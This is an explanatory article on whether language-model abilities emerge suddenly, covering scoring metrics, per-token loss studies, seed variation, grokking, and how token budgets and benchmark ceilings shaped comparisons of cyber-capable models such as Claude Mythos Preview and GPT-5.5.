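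*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes without relying on a pass-or-fail score. The changes occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The models are small, and abrupt changes within a single training run are a separate subject from abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. Still, the result counts against the view that every jump comes from the scoring.

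### Why the whole answer may matter

Users may care about the exact-match score even where a smoother score removes a jump. A bank transfer with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong. In the table above, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the share of usable answers from 11% to 60%. Someone who relies on the model would notice a large change, although the model makes only 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer on average.

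Hu and colleagues similarly object to replacing the metric. They are interested in scores such as exact match, and a smoother metric doesn't by itself show when those scores will rise. Token edit distance is better evidence of whether a model's arithmetic improved gradually, but exact match better shows whether anyone can use the model to do sums.

### Explaining a jump and predicting one

The last step of the argument is that the abilities were predictable. To show this, a forecaster has to choose a measure before training the larger model, extrapolate it, and convert the result into the score that matters. A smooth curve drawn afterwards is not enough. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the 2023 reply doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and called the abilities "still unpredictable" in that sense (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Wei's *Common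 arguments regarding emergent abilities* also lists the difficulty of prediction first among the reasons emergence is notable.

Hu and colleagues did make real predictions. If the loss on every token of an answer falls at the same rate, the chance of a correct answer should be about

$$P(N) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

with *c* and *α* now both positive. They fitted this relationship to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a programming test, one version of the method predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. That was their best result. On a task that asks for film titles, the same method predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%, an error of about a fifth. The new model was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one used for the fit, which is a much easier test than predicting across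 a tenfold gap.

The formula did worse on eight tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On five, success rates accelerated with model size more than the formula predicts. The other three were so hard that the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

Long chains of reasoning don't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if success at each step follows the formula, success at the whole chain can't accelerate relative to the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that models contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as size increases. This explanation fits their curves, but they describe their check of it as superficial.

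A later paper with the same first author shows why a continuous score may not be enough for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the right answer's probability with those of the other listed options, and it fell further when they converted the result to right-or-wrong accuracy.

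The difficulty comes from the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a four-option question. If it divides the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 60% on one wrong option, it fails. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability the model will give to particular wrong options as well as to the right one. Changes in how the model divides probability among the wrong options don't reliably cancel out when averaged over many questions. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so using it didn't restore the lost predictability.

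Research since then has found predictable improvement on some tasks and not on others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on whether loss in smaller models predicts task scores in larger ones. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the outcome at a given model size can also depend on the random starting values of the training run. Smaller models can also acquire some abilities through further training.

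More flexible methods make better predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens, without assuming a particular curve. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. This is encouraging, but claims about sudden abilities usually concern a single task, where the error could still be large.

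In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of initial training compute. They used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026, estimating the limit from earlier generations and checking it against later ones. On four of six tasks, the share of later models that scored within the estimated limit differed from the expected share by less than two percentage points. In mathematical reasoning, though, the limit for the same amount of compute kept rising over time, so a forecast based only on that compute would have been too low under any scoring rule.

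## Sudden changes that averages conceal

Although pass-or-fail scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden, averaging can hide a sudden change. A model may abruptly learn to predict one kind of text while its average loss over all text hardly moves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example. Early in training, over roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, language models quickly get better at using what came earlier in a passage. The change is obvious if you compare the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th, but it appears as only a small bump on the overall loss curve. Most such changes are too small to be visible on that curve.

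### How all-or-nothing skills can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how a smooth loss curve could consist entirely of small jumps. They suppose that predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills and facts, and that a network either has each one or lacks it. Some skills help with far more tokens than others. If we rank the skills from most to least used, the share of tokens that depend on skill *k* falls as a power law:

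$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here *α* is a positive constant, and *ζ*(*α* + 1) just makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that the loss on a token is *b* if the network lacks the skill it needs and *a* if the network has it. A network that has learned the *n* most used skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

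The sum covers the skills the network still lacks, and replacing it with an integral gives the power law on the right. Learning skill *k* removes about *α*/*k* of the loss that further learning could remove. With *α* = 0.4, the hundredth skill removes about 0.4% of it. But on the tokens that need that skill, the loss drops from *b* to *a* all at once.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with *N* parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to *N*, so the removable loss falls as *N*^(−*α*). Similarly, if a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills require larger training sets, and the removable loss falls as *D*^(−*α*/(*α* + 1)), where *D* is the number of training examples.

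The derivation assumes that each token depends on at most one skill, that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount, and that networks learn skills strictly in order of how often they are used. Michaud and colleagues found that several other assumptions about the size of the drops also give power laws or something close to them. They also treat skills as independent, which is harder to defend. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills appear in a similar order across model families, and that this order reflects which skills build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a rival "domino" model, which keeps the all-or-nothing skills but predicts a different relationship between training time and loss. Its prediction seems closer to published results, although the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes them either.

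To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks, whose frequencies followed the power law with *α* = 0.4. Each input contained a subtask label and 100 random bits, and the network had to predict whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that subtask was odd or even. The loss on a subtask typically stayed high until the network or training set reached a certain size, then dropped to almost zero. The average loss across subtasks fell roughly as a power law.

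Real text fits the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Each of those tokens may depend on several skills, but a token that depends on many skills would look much like one that a model learns gradually, so this evidence can't easily refute the theory. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also say a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

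Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested a related idea in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each of many individual tokens. The loss typically stayed high, fell over a limited interval and then levelled off. These falls had similar shapes but came at very different times. Many came early in training, and progressively fewer came later. Using only the distribution of these times and one shared shape, they closely reproduced how fast the average loss fell. The method worked whether they varied training time, the amount of data or model size.

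This is good evidence that a smooth average can conceal fairly concentrated learning in large models too. In the examples compared across separate runs, the same token's loss fell at about the same time in each run, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But fitting one S-curve to each token assumes a single main improvement, and an S-curve is itself continuous, so the result doesn't show that the underlying skills are all-or-nothing.

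The quantization model may also explain why scores jump on some benchmarks and not on others. A score should rise sharply if all the questions depend on one skill or on skills close together in the ranking, and gradually if the skills are spread along the ranking. A combined index that rises smoothly is therefore weak evidence that no single ability jumped.

### Splitting up the loss

A single token can depend on several skills that the network learns at different times, so even the loss on one token may still conceal sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method, POLCA, that splits up the loss on each token. Each training step moves the network's parameters slightly, and POLCA breaks that movement into directions and estimates how much each one contributed to the change in a token's loss. To a first approximation,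 the contribution is the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. POLCA then groups tokens whose loss changed in similar ways along the same direction.

They tried it on a network with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a one and others don't. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the positions of the digits but missed carrying:

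| Basis for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by POLCA's directions | 97% | 36% |

The middle column shows that POLCA can find a skill that the loss curves don't reveal. For the last column, Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if it comes after the average loss has flattened. Even a gentle curve has a moment of greatest acceleration, so the 36% measures when the changes happened, not how abrupt they were.

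A sudden drop along one direction also needn't produce a sudden improvement in the network's behavior, because movement in other directions may offset it. Kangaslahti and colleagues also used POLCA on a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where many of the groups matched simple grammatical patterns. Some of the curves fell suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth, so a user testing that model might not have noticed any jump.

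### Training the same network many times

Graphs of performance against model size usually show one training run per size. A run's result depends partly on its random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks of each size with 200 different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well and one that mostly failed.

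As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. The mean score therefore rose fairly smoothly, while the most common score leapt. To see why, suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and that a larger network raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%:

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful run | 40% | 60% |
| Mean score | 39% | 56% |
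| Most common score | 5% | 90% |

Someone who trained one network of each size would see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed 36% of the time, and might conclude that the ability requires the larger size. The reverse would happen 16% of the time. A failed run and a successful run do differ in ability, but much of the apparent size threshold is due to chance.

Size still mattered, since highly successful runs appeared quite abruptly once the networks had three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Exact-match scoring doesn't explain the two groups of runs, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

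Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, reset their last layers with 80 different seeds, and trained them further on news articles and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with half a billion parameters split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or better. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single peak across the 80 runs, so it did not reveal the two groups. The models near 0% failed because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split is only weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

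Averaging over runs doesn't always smooth out a jump. In another experiment, small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted either the correct grammatical rule or a simpler rule about word order. When sentences that favored the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training data, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, although some networks still applied the wrong rule and scored zero.

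Ordinary benchmarks may be less erratic. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the largest models, whose training loss had spiked. However, none of the models did better than guessing on the harder tests, so those tests could not have shown the models splitting into two groups. Models of the same size also agreed only moderately on individual questions, even when their overall scores were close.

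### An ability that comes before its display

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied networks that generate small pictures from a description. They trained the networks on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never learned to.

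Park and colleagues also strengthened the part of the network's internal representation of the description that stood for "blue". All five runs then produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps onward. Exaggerating the color in the prompt worked from about the same time. So did replacing the part of an earlier copy that reads the description with the same part from a finished network.

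The same interventions failed on copies of the network from earlier in training, so they could not have supplied the ability on their own, and something in the network must have changed. Park and colleagues conclude that the ability arrived suddenly and that the network only later learned to connect it to ordinary prompts. The evidence for this order is stronger than the evidence for suddenness, because they judged success by whether a classifier recognized the right size and color, which is a pass-or-fail measure.

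A similar gap appeared with photographs of faces. A network trained without any pictures of women with hats did not produce them from ordinary prompts within 2 million training steps, but with intervention it began to do so after about 500,000. Testing only with ordinary prompts would have missed this ability.

### A gradual process behind a sudden display

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a different kind of delay, called "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to handle new ones. The researchers trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000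 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

By studying the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did the sum. It represents numbers as angles and gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score of roughly

$$\sum_k A_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where *k* takes only five values and the *A*ₖ are constants. All five waves peak together at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

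They could then test earlier copies of the network for this method. One measure checks how well the network does with only the five waves. Another checks how much worse it does on its training examples when the waves are removed. By both measures, the network relied increasingly on the waves from about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only in the next stage, when the network discarded what it had memorized. A standard training penalty on large parameters drove the change, because the general method needs smaller parameters than memorization does.

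In Park's image networks, the ability seems to have arrived suddenly, about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts could bring it out. In Nanda's network, the mechanism grew gradually and only its effect on test accuracy was sudden. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because the five waves alone began to give better answers before the whole network did. But Nanda and colleagues could pick out those waves only because they had already studied the finished network.

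### From small networks to large ones

These methods detect different things, and none can replace the others:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on separate tokens or directions | Learning that the average conceals | Whether users would notice a jump |
| Many random seeds | How much of a jump is luck | What differs inside the successful networks |
| Intervention on internal states | An output the network can produce before prompts bring it out | When ordinary prompts will work |
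| Internal progress measures | A mechanism growing before the score rises | When the score will jump |

Concentrated learning on single tokens has the best support at large scale, from the runs by Wang and colleagues. The other findings come mostly from far smaller networks. POLCA needs heavy computation and frequent saved copies of the network, which may be impractical for large models. Nanda and colleagues' measures took a lot of manual work and apply only to one arithmetic task.

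Grokking experiments also differ from ordinary language-model training in the amount of data, the number of passes through it and the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the numerical results of these experiments carry over to ordinary training. They do report other cases in which an internal change came before the ability, such as language models that developed a structure for tracking syntax before they improved on a grammar test. But in nearly all of these cases, researchers knew what to look for because the ability had already appeared. To give an early warning, they would have to recognize the internal change before they had seen the ability.

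Luck may matter less in large models for tasks well within their reach, since larger networks generally succeeded more reliably in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. But some tasks will always be at the edge of what a model can learn, and no company will train its largest model 80 times to find out how often it learns them. When a new ability appears in a single run, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model's size made it likely or the run was lucky.

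## Spending limits, ceilings and floors

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. A spending limit narrows that range further by stopping models partway through tasks they would have finished. A jump in ability outside the range doesn't show in the scores unless someone later extends the test or raises the limit.

### What a larger budget adds

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, studied the effect of token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiments. AISI ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model used the same scaffold and made ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 5 to 30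 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarized it and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only a neutral acknowledgement.

They added existing results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

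One long run can show what the score would have been under every smaller budget. For a budget of *B* tokens, the average score over *n* attempts at pass-or-fail tasks is

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le B)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* ever succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and *κ*ᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it succeeded. The last factor is 1 if that number is within the budget and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that a model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. It also counts an attempt as a success if the model found the right answer but later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

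| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

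The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The software gains are small partly because testers already allow generous budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes the research, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

On HealthBench, a token budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing to scores, so generous budgets can't explain the results there. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and do little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, or that the scaffold or grading may have limited their scores.

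A cap can also hide the difference between two models. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 40 need less than a million tokens, 30 need about 5 million and 30 need about 20 million. An older model and a newer one can both do all of the short tasks. The older model can also do 10 of the middle tasks but none of the long ones, while the newer model can do 27 of the middle tasks and 20 of the long ones.

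| Token cap | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 40% |
| 10 million | 50% | 67% |
| 50 million | 50% | 87% |

A tester who keeps the lowest cap will report no progress. If the tester raises the cap to 50 million a year later, when a third model comes out that is exactly as capable as the second, the graph will jump from 40% to 87%. Of that 47-point rise, 37 points come from the previous year's model and ten from the new cap.

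The real results look somewhat like this. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably; gains from using fewer tokens were less consistent. According to AISI, newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

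### Long tasks run out of budget first

AISI compared token use with human working time on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The tokens needed rose roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Because this holds even for the runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI thinks the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens.

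AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. Token use rises faster under this rule than under AISI's power law, which implies that a week-long (40-hour) task should need at most about 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend.

A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine whether a model's time horizon is high. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

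AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its cyber tasks at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget increased the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. It also widened the gap between newer and older models, so the fitted trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

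The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. AISI's previous estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, also used 2.5 million tokens, so most of the apparent speed-up since then comes from looking at more recent models rather than from the larger budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the earlier trends, and that it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one.

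An increase from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings. At the pace measured with the lower budget, the best models would take six to eight months to improve that much. A tester who raised the budget after testing one model and before testing the next could therefore report that the second was half a year or more ahead of the trend, even if the two models were equally good.

### Equal tokens, equal cost or a plateau

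McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets. This removes the error in the example above, but one model's tokens may cost much more than another's. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. Mythos used 4.9 times fewer tokens, Mowshowitz notes, but each cost five times as much, so the two models cost about the same to run on the test.

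Comparing models at equal cost is better for someone deciding which model to buy, or asking what a criminal with a few hundred dollars could do. But prices change. If a company halves its price, the same model can do more per dollar, so a graph of score at equal cost will rise without any new training. Costa points to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which fixes the scaffold, sets budgets in weighted tokens and reports the cost next to the estimate of capability.

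Estimating what a well-funded attacker could do requires finding the plateau, the score at which more spending stops helping, but often nobody has reached it. All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they hit McFadyen and colleagues' cap. In AISI's earlier study, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If each doubling adds five points, going from 2 million tokens to 64 million adds 25, and the last five of those points take half of the final budget. At 50 million tokens, a single run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is cheap for a company or a state, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

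Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts under each of three caps:

| Average cost of an attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $100 |
| $8 | 20 | $40 |
| $20 | 25 | $80 |

The middle cap is the most economical. The highest cap buys five more successes for $1,200, or $240 each, because most of the extra money goes to attempts that fail anyway. But an attacker who needs only one success on a valuable target might pay that, so the most economical cap isn't necessarily the right one for judging danger.

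To date a jump in capability, it seems best to compare models' full curves of performance against budget, at matched budgets, and to report the costs alongside them. If one model is ahead at every budget, the choice of budget doesn't affect the ranking, but if the curves cross, which model is better depends on the budget.

### Picking the best of many attempts

A tester can also split a budget among several attempts instead of spending it all on one long one. Longer attempts hardly changed scores on HealthBench, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten attempts and counted the best, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78. On FrontierMath, however, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

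A best-of-ten score reflects a useful ability only if someone can tell which attempt is best. Running ten computer programs may show which one works best. A patient given ten different pieces of medical advice may not be able to tell which is best, and so is not obviously better off than a patient given one.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, defend testing for the best result a system can achieve. They argue that only estimates of average performance need large samples, and that the upper limit is what a system can do with enough resources and some human help past accidental obstacles. Finding that limit can be expensive. Their own attempt to have AI build an iPhone app cost about $1,000, and Anthropic's attempt to have it write a C compiler cost about $20,000.

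A separate error arises when testers pick the best model using the same noisy results they then report. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and a tester gives each model ten tries and reports the highest success rate. On average, the reported rate will be 79%, although no model is better than 50%.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, work out how this error behaves. If *L* models are equally good and each makes *G* tries, the best average overstates the true one by roughly

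$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single try. The formula exaggerates for small samples like the one above, but it shows that adding models makes the error larger and that quadrupling the tries halves it. When the models tend to fail on the same questions, the error is smaller but may shrink more slowly.

In real data the error in accuracy was modest. Fowler and colleagues gave 21 models ten tries at every question in 16 benchmarks, and for each question picked the model with the highest average. This overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by 8.7% at worst. Models get many questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so their averages vary little by chance. The error in estimated cost was much larger, 37.5% on average. To correct for it, Fowler and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of tries and checked the result against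 a statistical model of question difficulty and model skill. They admit that ten tries are few for this, since their simulations needed about 50 before the error shrank predictably.

Their headline result points in the opposite direction. After the correction, sending each question to the most suitable model would still make 54% fewer errors than always using the best single model. With ten tries from every model and a perfect, free judge to choose among the answers, the reduction reached 82%. The perfect judge accounts for much of this reduction. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the combined score was 100% with one try from each model. But 21 models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer more than 99% of the time, so the score is weak evidence of what the models know.

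### Tests that are too hard or too easy

The writer Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives an example of how a narrow test can create a jump. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a test made entirely of tasks that require an IQ of 120, it will score 0% for twenty years and then 100%. The early years show a floor effect, since the AI scores 0% whether its IQ is 101 or 119. After year 20 there is a ceiling effect, and a sudden gain of 30 points would not change its score.

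Both effects appeared on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models and found that the oldest and newest had nearly stopped gaining from extra tokens by the end of the budget, probably for opposite reasons. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get further into the attack, while the newest, Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps. A tester who saw only the two flat curves might wrongly conclude that each model had reached the limit of its ability.

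When a model nears the ceiling, its score becomes little more than a lower bound. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* records an earlier case of the same problem. The interval for Opus 4.5 extended past 20 hours, and METR didn't believe the upper end but had too few long tasks to rule it out.

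### Two versions of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software first. Skeptics soon pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cybersecurity tests. The disagreement came partly from ceilings and partly from a mix-up between versions.

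Mythos didn't stand out on easier tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, much like GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Harder tests separated the models better. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it scored 73% on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts.

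Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones looks larger when only full completions are counted. Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, a solid improvement on Opus 4.6's 16. But Mythos completed all 32 steps in 30% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token cap, so its average would probably be higher with a larger budget.

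A month after testing an early version of Mythos, AISI tested the stronger version that Anthropic had given to Glasswing's members. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the stronger version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* adds that no model, including the earlier Mythos, had finished Cooling Tower before. A model can make a lot of progress without finishing a test, though. According to AISI, the early version got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial controls, which were the test's main focus.

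Epoch AI sorted out much of the confusion in June. Its combined index of cybersecurity benchmarks, the Cyber-ECI, uses a modified version of the method behind the general ECI. The early Mythos came out very close to GPT-5.5, so people who called the two equal were right about the version they had seen. The later one was well ahead:

| Model | Lead over the trend since early 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
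| Mythos Preview, later version | 7 months | 3 to 13 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months | 1 to 5 months |

The intervals overlap, but some of the uncertainty, such as where the trend line runs, affects both models in the same direction. The difference between the models may therefore be more certain than the overlap suggests.

Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two were nearly saturated. Mythos gained a lot on two newer ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were not. A test can be saturated well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, though any maximum from 50% upward gave much the same result. For CyberGym, Epoch AI used a maximum of 95% but suspected that the true maximum was lower. If so, the test separates the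 best models even less than it appears to.

AISI's change of token budget could by itself produce a lead of about seven months, so it matters whether the models had equal budgets. For AISI's two simulated attacks, Epoch AI used only runs with 100 million tokens, except for one old model whose performance had levelled off well before that point. Many other scores came from the companies' own reports. Some benchmarks counted only the first attempt, while others counted success in any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts. The index can adjust for an easier scoring rule if the rule applied to every model on a benchmark, but not for a company that tried harder with its own model.

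Apart from the index, the evidence on building exploits includes a direct comparison, cited by Wiblin, in which Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits for the Firefox browser and Mythos produced 181. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos was well above trend because Anthropic had learned to make good use of a much larger model. If so, Mythos may have been a jump over time but not much of one relative to the resources used to train it.

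### Finding flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then work out how to use it. Nearly all the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI measure skill at using flaws. Because there was no good benchmark for finding them, Epoch AI looked at how many flaws organizations reported.

Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for running Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching. These counts therefore have the same weakness as a benchmark whose token budget rises when a new model arrives, and nobody knows the search budget before or after the increase.

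Firefox's security fixes can be used to roughly separate Mythos's effect from other causes. Firefox's developers made 25 fixes in January and 423 in April. Wiblin estimates that the number rose to about 65 a month in February and March, when the developers used a new scaffold with Opus 4.6. He attributes roughly 230 to 270 of April's fixes to Mythos. Without those, April's total would still have been more than twice the monthly number for February and March, so something else must have increased as well.

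AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding software flaws, tried to show that Mythos wasn't needed. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognized the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

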